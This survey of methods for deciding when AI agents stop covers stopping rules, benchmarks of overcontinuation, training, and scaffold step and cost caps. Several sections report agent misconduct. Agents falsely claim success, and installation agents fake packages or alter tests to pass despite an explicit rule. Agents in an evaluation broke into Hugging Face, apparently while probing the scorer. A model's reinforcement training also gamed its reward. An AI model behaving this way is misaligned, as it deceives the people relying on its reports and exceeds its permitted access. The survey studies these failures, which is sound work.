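# Training and scaffolding methods for teaching AI agents when to stop

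## What does stopping at the right time mean, and how is it measured?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing an action and seeing the result. Repairing a program, booking a trip or researching a question may take dozens or hundreds of these steps, and the agent could stop at any of them. Agents often get that choice wrong. Some report success on unfinished work. Others continue after the work is done, after it has become hopeless, or past the point where a person should have decided something, which is called overcontinuation. Overcontinuation wastes money and time, and an agent with access to real systems can do damage in the extra steps. Developers have tried many remedies, from a step limit to retraining the model. Comparing them requires a definition of the right moment to stop and a way to count how often agents stop too early or too late.

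### The agent loop and who ends it

A language model by itself only produces text. Software called a scaffold runs the commands the model writes, returns the results to it and can end the run, which is one attempt at one task from first action to last. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a program that fails a test of how it reads dates. The model writes a command to run the tests, and the scaffold executes it and returns the error message. The model opens the faulty file, changes a line and runs the tests again, and they pass. The model then writes a short summary with no further command, and the scaffold ends the run.

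Here the model ended the run, simply by not asking for anything more. Most agent software depends on some signal of this kind. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, surveyed 17 widely used frameworks and found 13 that rely on the model: on a fixed phrase in its text, on a call to a special finishing tool, or on a turn without any tool call. In three the scaffold's own logic decides, and the documentation of the last one leaves the matter open. (They picked the frameworks by hand, so the count is no estimate for agent software at large.)

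Scaffolds usually have a hard cap as a backup, which ends the run whatever the agent is doing. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, allows 500 steps per run by default. Reaching the cap is not evidence that the task is complete. A monitor, which is a separate model or rule that reads the run in progress, can also end a run. OpenHands has a simple monitor that marks a run as stuck when the agent gets into a loop. But OpenHands also marks a run as finished whenever the model replies with text and no tool call, so an agent that stops halfway through a task gets the same label as one that has completed it.

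The model's own signal to stop is convenient but unreliable. In one telecom support run that Wang and colleagues recorded, the model called the finishing tool even though the customer's connection measured 27.5 Mbps, far below the required 200. When they tested the rule that a turn without a tool call hands back control, 45.5% of runs stalled because the model wrote a message when it should have acted.

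### Three reasons to stop

In the easiest case, the coding agent should stop because the tests pass and nothing else remains to be done. It should also stop if the test needs a database password that it does not have and cannot get, because the task will not succeed and every further edit wastes money. A third case arises when the only repair drops a date format that some customers may still use. The agent could make that change and the tests would pass, but the decision belongs to whoever owns the program, so the agent should stop even though it could probably finish.

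A method built to detect one kind of stopping failure can miss others. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) sorts agent failures into types and defines a "termination miss" as any reasoning or tool call after the agent has produced its final answer. An agent that spends all night on a missing password never produces a final answer, so this definition doesn't count its failure to stop as a termination miss.

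Checks on completion have a similar gap. In *When May an Agent Stop?*, Liu (2026) built a verifier that accepts an agent's claim to be done only if every required part of the answer traces back to a valid tool result and comes out the same when recalculated. If any check fails, the agent must continue. Liu points out that a failed check does not prove that recovery is impossible, and that declaring a run stuck takes a separate rule. With the verifier alone, the agent without the password would keep working until it hit the cap.

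In the clearest conflict between methods, a low probability of being right leads one model to continue and another to give up. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to decide when to stop collecting a patient's answers and let a second model make the diagnosis. In one stage of training, the correct decision was to stop if a diagnosis made at that moment would be right at least half the time, and otherwise to continue. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) has a model abandon its reasoning when the chance of a correct answer falls below a set level.

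The two numbers don't contradict each other, because one measures the agent's chance of being right if it answers now and the other measures its chance of being right eventually. Both are high for a finished task and low for a hopeless one. For a task worth continuing, the first is low and the second is high. An agent has to track both, because the first alone can't distinguish unfinished tasks from hopeless ones and the second alone can't distinguish them from finished ones.

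Neither number reflects whether a decision belongs to someone else, and when it does, the order of events also matters. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Leading models cancelled the flight before discovering that there was no suitable seat and telling the user, so they stopped only after taking an irreversible action. In 166 of the benchmark's 263 task pairs, the reason not to act is visible from the request or the list of tools. In the other 97, the agent has to find it while carrying out the task.

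### The stopping condition

Let a success be worth V, and let p be the chance that the run will succeed if it goes on to the end. Let c be the expected cost of the steps that remain, and r the payoff from stopping now. Seeing the run through is worth it only if

pV − c > r, which is the same as p > (c + r)/V.

With V = 10 and c = 3, the threshold is 0.3 if stopping earns nothing. If the agent can hand the task to a person, and doing so is worth 1, the threshold rises to 0.4 because continuing has to beat a better alternative. The formula doesn't include money already spent, so an agent with a 20% chance of success should stop whether it has spent 5 or 50.

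Most published rules are versions of this one. Davidov and colleagues set the value of a correct answer at 1 and give further reasoning no penalty, so their rule simply compares p with r. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, consider when an agent should hand over to a human. If a wrong action is four times as bad as taking up the human's time, acting has an expected loss of 4(1 − p) and asking has a loss of 1, so the agent should act only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Unlike the basic formula, their version accounts for the possibility that a wrong result is worse than no result. If a failed run in the example also did damage worth 5, the threshold with a handover available would rise from 0.4 to 0.6.

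Models do not have the right threshold by default. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models a prediction task and an estimate of how accurate the prediction was likely to be, then let each model act or escalate (pass the decision to a human). Qwen3.5-9B escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was about 56%, while GPT-5-nano did so at about 91%. Neither size nor model family predicted a model's threshold. The study tested single decisions, not decisions made during a long run, but a developer who swaps one model for another may be changing the stopping rule without knowing it.

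Besides finishing the job or stopping now, an agent can take one more step and then decide again. Suppose the remaining cost of 3 splits into 1 for a test that will show for certain whether the repair can work and 2 for the rest of the job. If p is 0.2, which is under the threshold, and stopping earns nothing, committing to the whole job has an expected return of 2 − 3 = −1. Running the test first costs 1, and one time in five it shows that the repair can work, after which the agent spends 2 to gain 10. The expected return is then 0.2 × 8 − 1 = 0.6, so the test is worth running even though the whole job is not yet worth committing to. The threshold for running the test is 0.125, compared with 0.3 for finishing the job (or about 0.14 compared with 0.4 if a handover is worth 1). All of the gain comes from being able to stop after a bad result, so an agent that would continue regardless should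 use the higher threshold.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) measures this effect in a 40-step simulation of a small model that can pass a task to a stronger one. A rule that ignores the option to wait requires a 0.828 chance of success at the first step. The average chance is 0.60, so the rule hands over 62% of tasks almost immediately. When the calculation includes the option to wait, the threshold stays between 0.02 and 0.08 until the last step, where it rises to 0.75. Accuracy increases from 93.4% to 96.0%, and the cost is lower. The effect depends on a low cost per step. When steps cost ten times as much, the best policy hands over the task during the first half of the run, almost regardless of the evidence.

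Shaikh designed the simulated signals to be informative, so the figures illustrate the theory but don't measure how real agents perform. When Shaikh made p wrong by making 30% of the doomed tasks look promising, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the model asked for help less often.

### Two errors, counted together

A stopping rule can fail to stop a run that should have been stopped (a false continue) or stop a run that would have succeeded (a false abort). The table gives invented figures for 100 runs, of which 40 would succeed if left alone and 60 would fail.

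| Rule | Failing runs stopped | False continues | False aborts | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never stop | 0 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Stop every run | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Cautious monitor | 30 | 30 | 2 | 38 |
| Aggressive monitor | 54 | 6 | 20 | 20 |

A developer could truthfully advertise that the aggressive monitor catches 90% of failing runs, even though it also aborts half the runs that would have succeeded. Which monitor is better depends on the value of a success relative to the remaining cost of a run. With V = 10 and a remaining cost of 3 per run, a false abort forgoes 7 and a false continue wastes 3. The net return is then 176 with the cautious monitor, 122 with the aggressive one, and 100 with no stopping at all. If a success is worth only half as much, the aggressive monitor is better, with a net return of 22 against −14 for the cautious one.

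Published measurements do not always capture both wrongly continuing and wrongly stopping. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) made solvable tasks impossible by removing the tools that every successful run had used. Their false continue rate is the share of these impossible tasks on which an agent continues, and the lowest rate among nine models was 23.5%. An agent that refused every task would score zero, the best possible result, so they also report the success rate on the original, solvable tasks. This helps, but a success rate does not separate tasks the agent wrongly refused from tasks it tried and failed.

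AgentAbstain pairs each task that the agent should carry out with a near-copy in which one change makes acting wrong. The agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so always acting or always refusing scores zero. An agent that acts at random gets at most 25% of pairs right on average, which it reaches by acting half the time. The best of 17 models reached 59.5%. To count as stopping, the agent must explicitly refuse or ask a question rather than stay silent. If the task would change something, the critical action must also be absent from the log.

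The trade-off also appears when an agent must judge whether a task is done. Liu tested each stopping method on 22 tasks, with three runs per task from a point where work was missing but recoverable and three from a point where everything needed was already there, for 66 runs of each kind. An ordinary controller stopped too soon in 40 of the incomplete cases and never continued needlessly. A language model that reviewed the whole record stopped too soon in 18 but sent the agent back to work in 21 of the complete cases. Across both sets, it produced 64 properly supported answers, compared with the controller's 92. Liu's verifier made neither error and produced 97. It used about 4,650 more tokens per run than the controller, and it needs a trusted list of what a complete answer must contain, which Liu's synthetic tasks provide but many real requests don't.

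### How training can change when a model stops

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further on example inputs paired with desired outputs, adjusting its weights to make those outputs more likely. For stopping, the input is a run up to some point and the output is "stop" or "continue". The model may learn a shortcut, such as stopping whenever the conversation is long. In CaRT, Liu and colleagues countered this with near-identical pairs. They looked for a question and answer that raised the success rate of the diagnosis by at least 50%, and labelled that point "stop". Then they swapped in a different last question that left the success rate below 30%, and labelled the result "continue". Another model wrote a reason for each label, and the model being trained learned to give the reason before the decision.

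DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on written-out calculations of expected cost. The model then chose correctly between acting and escalating almost every time, even on a kind of task that wasn't in its training. When they withheld the accuracy figure, it chose correctly about 84% of the time. The arithmetic of stopping is apparently easy to teach, but knowing the accuracy to use in it is harder.

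Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. The model attempts tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. With a task reward, the score might be 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they do not. Further steps then carry no penalty and stopping earns no reward, so c and r in the stopping condition are both zero, and so is the threshold. The model therefore never gains by stopping while it has any chance of success. Developers can change this by penalizing length, rewarding a justified stop, or scoring the decision itself. Liu and colleagues scored the decision in a further stage of CaRT, giving +1 for a correct choice between stopping and continuing and −1 for a wrong one.

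That stage used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method in which the model attempts the same task several times and each attempt is scored relative to the group's average. If two of eight runs succeed, the average is 0.25, so a success is 0.75 above it and a failure 0.25 below. (GRPO normally also divides by the spread of the scores.) Comparing runs on the same task keeps the model from being rewarded just because a task is easy or penalized just because it is hard. But when all eight runs fail and score zero, the model learns nothing from them, including that it could have stopped sooner.

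## How often do agents carry on when they should stop, and why?

How often agents carry on too long varies widely. Even on one benchmark of impossible tasks, agents fail to stop on anywhere from under 3% to over 99% of tasks, depending on the model, the kind of task and whether the model has to write a plan first. Impossible tasks give the clearest counts because researchers can make a task impossible on purpose and see which agents stop. It is harder to measure how often agents carry on after a run goes wrong halfway or after they reach the goal.

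### Tasks made impossible on purpose

Cheng and colleagues looked for tools whose removal would make a task impossible. They ran GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 on 2,327 tasks from four benchmarks and compared the tools each model called when it succeeded. If the task is to pay an invoice, for example, one model might look the invoice up by number and another by customer, but all three call the payment tool. Removing the payment tool makes the task impossible, whereas removing one of the lookup tools might only make it harder. This method produced 1,036 tasks that were meant to be impossible. Two annotators checked 283 of them and confirmed that 268 were. Most of the mistakes they could explain occurred because a remaining tool did the same job as the removed one.

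The system prompt told the agents to judge whether the task was feasible before acting and, if a required tool was missing, to reply only with the word STOP and the reason, without trying workarounds. GPT-5.5 still continued on 23.5% of the impossible tasks and Qwen3.5-9B on 73.9%. The models differed most on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for shops and airlines, where GPT-OSS-120B continued on 25.2% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 99.1%. Agents would presumably continue more often if the prompt never mentioned stopping, though the study did not test that.

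Continuing used two to five times as many tokens as stopping, depending on the model. The absolute amounts were small (at most about 10,000 tokens per run on average) because no run lasted more than ten turns. Cheng and colleagues also checked by hand 100 false continues in which a model had answered an impossible task. In 91 of them, the model had written a final answer without calling the tools the task required. The user of such an agent is more likely to get an unsupported answer than a large bill. The researchers suspect that the models had memorized answers from public benchmarks.

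Reasoning before acting cut the false continue rate by 14.6 percentage points for two mid-sized Qwen3.5 models. The largest Qwen3.5 model did slightly worse with reasoning (44.7%) than without (40.0%) because, instead of stopping, it tended to suggest outside services the user could try. Larger models weren't consistently better at stopping either. The largest Qwen3.5 model continued less often than the smallest, but the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model continued more often than the 70-billion-parameter one.

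The biggest improvement came from splitting the work between a planner, which breaks the task into steps, and an executor, which carries them out. One of the headline comparisons is a fall from 54.6% to 17.5%. It sets DeepSeek-V4-Pro working alone against DeepSeek-V4-Pro carrying out plans made by GPT-5.5, so part of the gain comes from handing the decision to a model that was already better at it. It is more informative to compare each model alone with the same model as planner:

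| Model | False continues when working alone | False continues when planning for another model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 12.6–17.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 15.8–19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 57.8% | 2.6–4.1% |

All four models stopped more often as planners, and the two that were worst alone became the best. But Cheng and colleagues tested these pairs only on the impossible tasks, so nobody has measured how many solvable tasks these planners would have turned down. Planning first makes models more willing to stop, but we don't yet know whether it makes them better at choosing when to stop.

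### Asking the agent in mid-run

An agent can tell from the start that a tool is missing, but many runs go wrong later, and the agent has to notice while it works. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do this by replaying finished runs. The researchers logged every turn as an agent worked through a task, then showed the same model its own run up to the first turn, up to the second, and so on, together with the tokens used so far. Each time, the model had to give a range for the budget it still needed or answer "impossible". A run of ten turns yields nine predictions to compare with what happened.

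They tested five models in four environments. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, Search-R1 contains questions that take several searches to answer, and SWE-bench contains real bug reports from open-source programs. Warehouse simulates an electronics distributor with limits on time, storage space and spending.

In all twenty combinations of model and environment, when a model's range missed the true cost, it was more often too low than too high. Weaker models tended to be more optimistic than stronger ones. On runs that eventually failed, the models still rated success as feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and that share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the budget.

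Skill at the task was only weakly correlated with this kind of judgment (about 0.35). On Sokoban, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56.2% of the puzzles and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 39.1%, but Gemini was far better at recognizing its own failures. It scored 79.9% on a measure that penalizes both missed failures and false alarms, while Opus scored 16.0%.

The models may have been capable of better, since Lin and colleagues ran them with reasoning turned off or set low. The test also counts a prediction of "impossible" as correct if that particular run failed within its limit, even if a second attempt at the same task would have succeeded. It therefore measures how well a model predicts the outcome of its own run, which is a looser standard than recognizing that a task is hopeless.

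### Stopping on the agent's own word

Lin and colleagues then worked out what would have happened if the scaffold had ended each run at the first "impossible". The rule would have saved between 28% (Opus) and 64% (GPT-5.2 Instant) of the tokens that went into failed runs, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Savings that large may seem at odds with models that recognize failure so late. But a single early alarm is enough to end a run, and the totals depend heavily on one environment:

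| Environment | Tokens saved on failed runs (range over five models) | False "impossible" answers (five models together) |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0–19% | 2 |
| Sokoban | 11–48% | 15 |
| SWE-bench | 7–51% | 0 |
| Warehouse | 42–91% | 545 |

Warehouse had the largest savings and nearly all the false alarms. It is also the most artificial case, because a warehouse has no natural point of success. The researchers instead added a cash target and resource limits to finished runs, chosen so that half the runs met them. The reported false-abort rates of 2.2% to 6.6% are also misleadingly low, because the researchers divided the false alarms by all predictions, including those made on failing runs. On Warehouse runs that met their target, GPT-5.2 Instant wrongly answered "impossible" more than a quarter of the time.

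On SWE-bench, the benchmark closest to ordinary work, the rule produced no false alarms in 2,560 predictions but caught only 44 of 125 failing runs. That is a good trade-off for a developer who cares mostly about not stopping runs that would have succeeded. The saving was calculated from logged runs and would be somewhat smaller in practice, because a live agent would have to answer the extra question at every turn.

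### Training the judgment

Models can learn to judge better whether a task is still feasible, at least on a small scale. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 794 partial Sokoban runs, each paired with the correct answer. Its accuracy at telling feasible from impossible positions rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Half the test positions were feasible, so guessing would have scored 50%. Before fine-tuning, the model probably scored so far below that because it failed to answer in the required form, and Lin and colleagues attribute much of the gain to learning the format.

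With more training, the model missed fewer impossible positions but raised more false alarms. In one series, it caught 75% of impossible positions after two passes through the data and called no feasible positions impossible. After five passes, it caught 87% but called 6% of feasible positions impossible.

Without this preparation, reinforcement learning failed to teach the model to predict the remaining cost as a range. The reward was 0.2 for a correct "impossible", up to 1.8 for a narrow range that contained the true remaining cost, and nothing for any other answer. The untrained model rarely produced a good range and averaged 0.02. It could average 0.10 by always answering "impossible", which was correct for half the positions. Two of three training runs learned to do this, even though the researchers had weighted the reward to discourage it. The third learned to give single numbers instead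 of ranges. It distinguished feasible from impossible positions 90.5% of the time but never earned the larger reward.

The fine-tuned model avoided the trap because it could already earn more than 0.10 by answering properly. Reinforcement learning then improved some of its cost estimates. In the best case, the typical error fell from 54% to 28%, but even then the estimated range contained the true cost only 47% of the time. Accuracy on feasibility stayed near 90%.

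The 90% figure comes from a small puzzle with one box, and these results do not carry over well to harder tasks. After the same two-stage training on SWE-bench, the model correctly judged whether a task was feasible only 28.9% of the time, and nearly half its answers were malformed. Models trained in one environment and tested in another kept between 17% and 36% of their reward.

### Finished, and still going

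An agent can also complete a task and then fail to end the run. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Done, But Not Sure*, using 1,000 tasks in simulated houses, such as finding a lamp and turning it on. The agent sees only what a camera on its body would show. It is not told whether its actions worked, and it must end each task by reporting the result. The simulator checks the state of the house and the report separately, so completing a task without reporting it counts as a separate kind of failure.

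InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 household tasks, but in 201 of those it used up its steps without ever reporting that it had done so. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this only four times. Measuring only how often agents reach the goal hides this failure. Doubao-Seed-1.8 reached the goal about as often as InternVL (40.4% against 39.9%), but it both reached the goal and reported it correctly in 37.1% of tasks, compared with InternVL's 17.4%.

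Agents that ended a task correctly did so, on average, within one or two steps of reaching the goal. Those that didn't stop then mostly kept navigating around the house, and a higher step limit would probably have let them wander longer.

Other models had the opposite problem and reported success falsely. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 69.9% of tasks and GPT-5.4 in 54.0%. Across the ten models that Chen and colleagues examined closely, the agent had made no progress in between 65% and 88% of these cases. Instructions to report sooner might recover InternVL's lost successes, but they would be the wrong advice for Claude Sonnet 4.

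Chen and colleagues also tested whether agents fail to report because they spend their steps bumping into obstacles. They added two signals, one for a blocked path and one for an object out of reach, neither of which reveals whether the task is done. For Qwen3.6-27B, the share of tasks that ended without a report fell by 17.6 points. InternVL also hit fewer obstacles, but its share did not fall. Getting stuck explains part of the problem for some models and apparently none of it for others. The setting is also unusually hard, because these agents had to judge from a picture whether the task was done, while a coding agent can rerun the tests and read the result.

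### Inventing a way to finish

Besides stopping or trying forever, the coding agent in the example without a database password could fake whatever the password was supposed to unlock. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026), a project report from Uppsala University, tested this situation with agents that install software. Each test program needed a package that the agent had no legitimate way to get, for instance because it sat on a private company server. If the program's tests passed at the end, the agent must have written a fake package or altered the tests.

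SetupX, an existing installation agent running Qwen3.5-Plus, faked the package in all 16 runs when no rule forbade it. Matter then added a rule to the prompt that forbade replacements and told the agent to report that the program could not be set up. The agent still faked the package in 15 of 24 runs. In one of those 15, it recalled the rule, built the fake anyway and called it "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround".

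A run like this is overcontinuation, because the agent passed the point where it should have stopped and told someone. Neither a step count nor a stuck-run detector would flag it, since it ends on its own and reports success. In most cases SetupX accepted the result.

Forbidding the shortcut more firmly brought back the problem of agents carrying on when they should stop. Matter built a simpler agent whose instructions told the model to stop and name any package it could not obtain. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in all 16 runs. Qwen3.5-Plus faked the package in three runs and kept working until the 60-step limit in the other 13, although it could have used its finishing tool to explain the failure. Qwen stopped reliably only when Matter added a separate reporting tool that ended the run. The samples are small and cover only two impossible programs, but the difference between 16 reports and none is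 unlikely to be due to chance.

The same habit can do harm outside a test. In its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI (2026) traced a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to its own agents, which were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. Matter describes the agents' tasks as impossible under the configuration they had, and the break-in as a search for a workaround. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated separately and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, so overcontinuation is at most part of the explanation.

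### Do failing runs take longer?

Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* that three coding agents' failed runs on SWE-bench were consistently longer than their successful ones, as one would expect if agents keep going when they should stop. The failed runs also varied more in length. In one case, the agent Prometheus correctly worked out why a program was ignoring a setting, then spent so long gathering further context that it hit a limit before writing a fix.

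Failed runs may be longer than successful ones because of differences between tasks more than because of how agents behave. Hard tasks produce both longer runs and more failures, so length and failure go together whether or not agents persist too long. Suppose nine of ten runs on an easy task succeed, taking 22 steps each, and the tenth fails after 18. On a hard task, two runs succeed in 64 steps each and eight fail after 58. Across both tasks, the failed runs average 54 steps and the successful ones 30, even though the successful runs were longer on each task.

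Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, checked for this using 9,374 runs by 19 agents, nearly all of which had attempted the same 500 tasks. When they compared runs on the same task, the relationship reversed, with successful runs longer than failed ones. Agents that gathered more context before editing and tested more afterwards succeeded more often, and both activities add steps to a run.

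As Mehtiyev and Assunção acknowledge, this comparison is also limited because the runs on a given task come from different agents, and a stronger agent may both test more and succeed more. Neither comparison shows whether one agent's longer attempts at the same task are the ones that fail, and without that evidence a monitor can't treat length as a warning. Length alone is a weak signal to stop. On one task in their data, two agents took 37 and 36 steps. The first made a single clean edit and succeeded, while the second edited the code repeatedly, produced 28 syntax errors and failed.

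Their data also give a rough idea of how much work goes into tasks beyond every agent. All 19 agents failed the same 55 tasks, which took up 12.4% of all the computing. Much of that waste would have been hard to foresee. Twelve of the unsolved tasks required changing at most ten lines in a single file, and human annotators had judged that each would take less than an hour. The best agents found the right file in all twelve and edited it in ten, which would look like progress to an agent during the run.

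### Which causes have evidence behind them?

Optimism is the best measured of the suggested causes, but measuring it does not show that it makes agents continue. Nobody in these studies made an agent less optimistic and then watched whether it stopped sooner. Lin and colleagues' replays also suggest that it can't be the whole story. Leaving Warehouse aside, the models answered "impossible" at least once in 257 of 774 failed runs. In a third of the failures, then, the model was capable of giving a warning, but nothing in the ordinary agent loop asked for one. (The question concerned a fixed budget, which the agent had not been working under when it produced the run, so carrying on was not necessarily a mistake at the time.)

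The argument against rewarding only success rests mostly on the arithmetic of the stopping condition, since under such a reward any chance of success makes another step worthwhile. None of these studies compared otherwise identical agents trained with and without such a reward. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the largest Llama model persists because its training favored engagement over refusal, but they inferred this from its outputs. The closest thing to an experiment is the failed reinforcement learning on Sokoban, where a small reward for answering "impossible" led a model to give that answer every time. Rewards can evidently change this judgment a great deal, but we can only guess how much ordinary training rewards are responsible for the present habits of large models.

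Agents may also carry on because their training data contains too few impossible tasks. The Sokoban model learned to recognize impossible positions from a few hundred examples, as one would expect if it had seen few before. But examples can also correct a fault with a different cause, and the same approach helped little on SWE-bench.

GRPO, a training method that compares several attempts at the same task, may also contribute to agents carrying on too long. In its original form, it divides a run's score, measured against the group's average, by the run's length, so long failures get a weaker correction per token than short ones. If two failed runs each score 0.25 below the average, each token gets a penalty of 0.00025 in a 1,000-token run but only 0.000025 in a 10,000-token run. Dividing by a fixed number instead would remove the difference. The bias follows from the formula, but no experiment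 here shows how much of an agent's persistence it accounts for.

The most direct experimental evidence concerns the instructions and the scaffold, because researchers can change them without changing the model. Matter gave Repo2Run, another installation agent, a rule against fake packages and a tool for reporting the problem, but it still faked the package or altered the tests in 13 of 16 runs. Its standard prompt stressed getting the tests to pass, and the scaffold repeated this reminder after every step. With a shorter prompt that put less weight on the tests, and without the reminder, the same model with the same rule and tool reported the problem in all 16 runs and faked nothing. Matter made these changes together, so it isn't clear which one made the difference. Rewording the task alone had no effect on the simpler agent Matter had built. With no rule and no reporting tool, that agent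 faked the package in all 24 runs when told to make the tests pass, and in all 24 when told only to report whether they passed.

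## What do step, cost and time limits in the scaffold achieve?

Changing the scaffold is usually the cheapest remedy for overcontinuation, because it needs no training and works with any model. The simplest change is a hard cap, which limits the cost of a bad run but may also end a run that was about to succeed. A well-chosen cap can lose few successful runs. In *More with Less*, Gao and Peng (2025) capped three models at the number of steps that three quarters of their runs had stayed within, and told the models after every step how many remained. Costs fell by 24% to 68%, while the number of tasks solved out of 100 changed by between −5 and +2. The message about remaining steps seems to explain much of this result, because the same caps without it would have lost more of the successes.

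### What happens at the limit

With a hard cap, the scaffold counts the steps, tokens, money or minutes a run has used and stops calling the model once the total reaches the limit. Developers tend to set several limits at once, because a step limit does nothing about a single command that never returns and a time limit does little about an agent that quickly loads huge files. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) ran mini-SWE-agent, a small open-source coding scaffold, with limits of 120 commands, $5 and 40 minutes, plus two minutes for any one command. Some of these limits may never take effect. *CodeClash* (2025), a coding benchmark, gave the same scaffold 30 turns and $1 for each round of editing. Runs almost never reached the cost limit, but some models often used all their turns.

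When a run reaches a limit, some scaffolds discard the unfinished work and others submit it as it stands. In Gao and Peng's study, the scaffold saved changes only after the agent called a finishing tool, so a run that hit the limit could leave nothing behind even if the repair was already in the files. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* instead scored whatever file the agent had left in the required place. Submitting unfinished work rarely leads to success, judging by *setting limits*, a UK AI Security Institute guide to its evaluation software. That software still scores runs that reach a limit, but the score is nearly always "incorrect".

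A scaffold can also return a label to whoever started the run, showing why it ended. According to *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025), mini-swe-agent returns the status "LimitsExceeded" when a run reaches its step or cost limit and "Submitted" when the agent has declared the task complete. The Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, likewise ends each run with a message that has a field showing whether the run succeeded or reached a limit. The calling program can then try again or ask a person.

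*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) argues that every automated loop should end in a named state (success, nothing to do, blocked, stalled or exhausted) and that running out of budget should never count as success. Of 50 loop designs in a public catalogue, 74% named their end states. Macedo read the designs but did not run them, so the count shows what developers intend but not whether naming end states improves results.

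### Why one cap doesn't fit every task

Suppose an agent faces ten tasks. Six are solvable and need 15, 20, 25, 30, 60 and 80 steps, while the other four are unsolvable and the agent would work on them forever if nothing stopped it. The table shows what would happen under three different step caps.

| Cap | Tasks solved | Steps on solved tasks | Steps on solvable tasks cut off | Steps on hopeless tasks |
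|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4 | 90 | 60 | 120 |
| 50 | 4 | 90 | 100 | 200 |
| 80 | 6 | 230 | 0 | 320 |

Raising the step limit from 50 to 80 solves the two hard tasks, but 120 of the 160 extra steps go to hopeless ones. Lowering it to 30 saves money, but the hopeless tasks still cost more than the four solved ones. It would be better to stop the hopeless runs at step 10 and let the others continue, but a step limit can't distinguish them because all ten runs have the same step count at that point.

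Both problems appear in real runs. Gao and Peng first ran Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 on 100 bug reports and feature requests from SWE-bench Verified without any limit. Across the three models, 74 runs were longer than the 75th percentile for their model. Of these, 29 (39%) succeeded, compared with about 82% of the shortest quarter of runs. A silent cap at the 75th percentile would still have cut off those 29 runs, out of 200 successes in total.

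*SWE-smith* (2025) trained a coding model called SWE-agent-LM-32B. Most of the model's failed runs continued until they hit the turn or cost limit, so its average cost depended heavily on where the developers set that limit.

A cap meant to save money also needs regular adjustment. In *SWE-agent* (2024), three quarters of GPT-4's successful runs on SWE-bench finished within 18 turns. A year later, Gao and Peng found that five leading agents had median run lengths of 41 to 58 turns on SWE-bench Verified, so a cap that suited the first agent would have stopped most runs by the later ones. OpenHands avoids this problem with a default limit of 500 steps, which is far above normal run lengths, but this limit only stops runaway runs and doesn't reduce ordinary waste.

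### What different caps cost

A step limit is a sensible way to control cost because the scaffold normally sends the whole history back to the model at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a 10-step run reads 55,000 tokens in total and a 20-step run reads 210,000. *TurnCost* (2026) found that the number of turns accounted for 84% of the variation in the logarithm of a run's cost, while the size of tool outputs accounted for 4%.

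Gao and Peng capped turns at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of each model's turn counts in unlimited runs, which were 44, 52 and 64 for Claude. In another version, the agent started with the middle limit and received one extension to the highest if it ran out. All the capped agents saw how many turns they had left. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 100 and the total cost.

| Model | No limit | 25th percentile | 50th | 75th | 50th, extended to 75th |
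|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75 ($585) | 60 ($313) | 63 ($384) | 71 ($447) | 70 ($387) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63 ($408) | 26 ($51) | 52 ($82) | 65 ($129) | 64 ($98) |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 ($322) | 49 ($120) | 57 ($163) | 57 ($198) | 59 ($174) |

Gao and Peng recommend the 75th percentile as the best fixed limit, but the best choice depends on how much a solved task is worth. Removing Claude's 64-turn limit produced four more solutions for an extra $138, or about $35 each, compared with an average of $6.30 per solution under the limit. A developer willing to pay $50 per solution would do better without the limit. However, Gao and Peng ran each setting only once on 100 tasks, so differences of a few tasks could be due to chance, including Gemini's gain of two, which they attribute to a "moderate sense of urgency".

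The savings are probably smaller in practice, because the totals count every input token at full price, while providers usually give a large discount on recently processed (cached) text. *TurnCost* estimates that ignoring this discount overstates the cost of a run about sevenfold on average when caching works nearly perfectly. With the discount, the percentage savings would probably shrink too, since the 75th-percentile cap reduced the number of turns by only 13% to 28%. About $65 of Gemini's $278 saving apparently came from avoiding the higher price that Google charged for prompts over 200,000 tokens.

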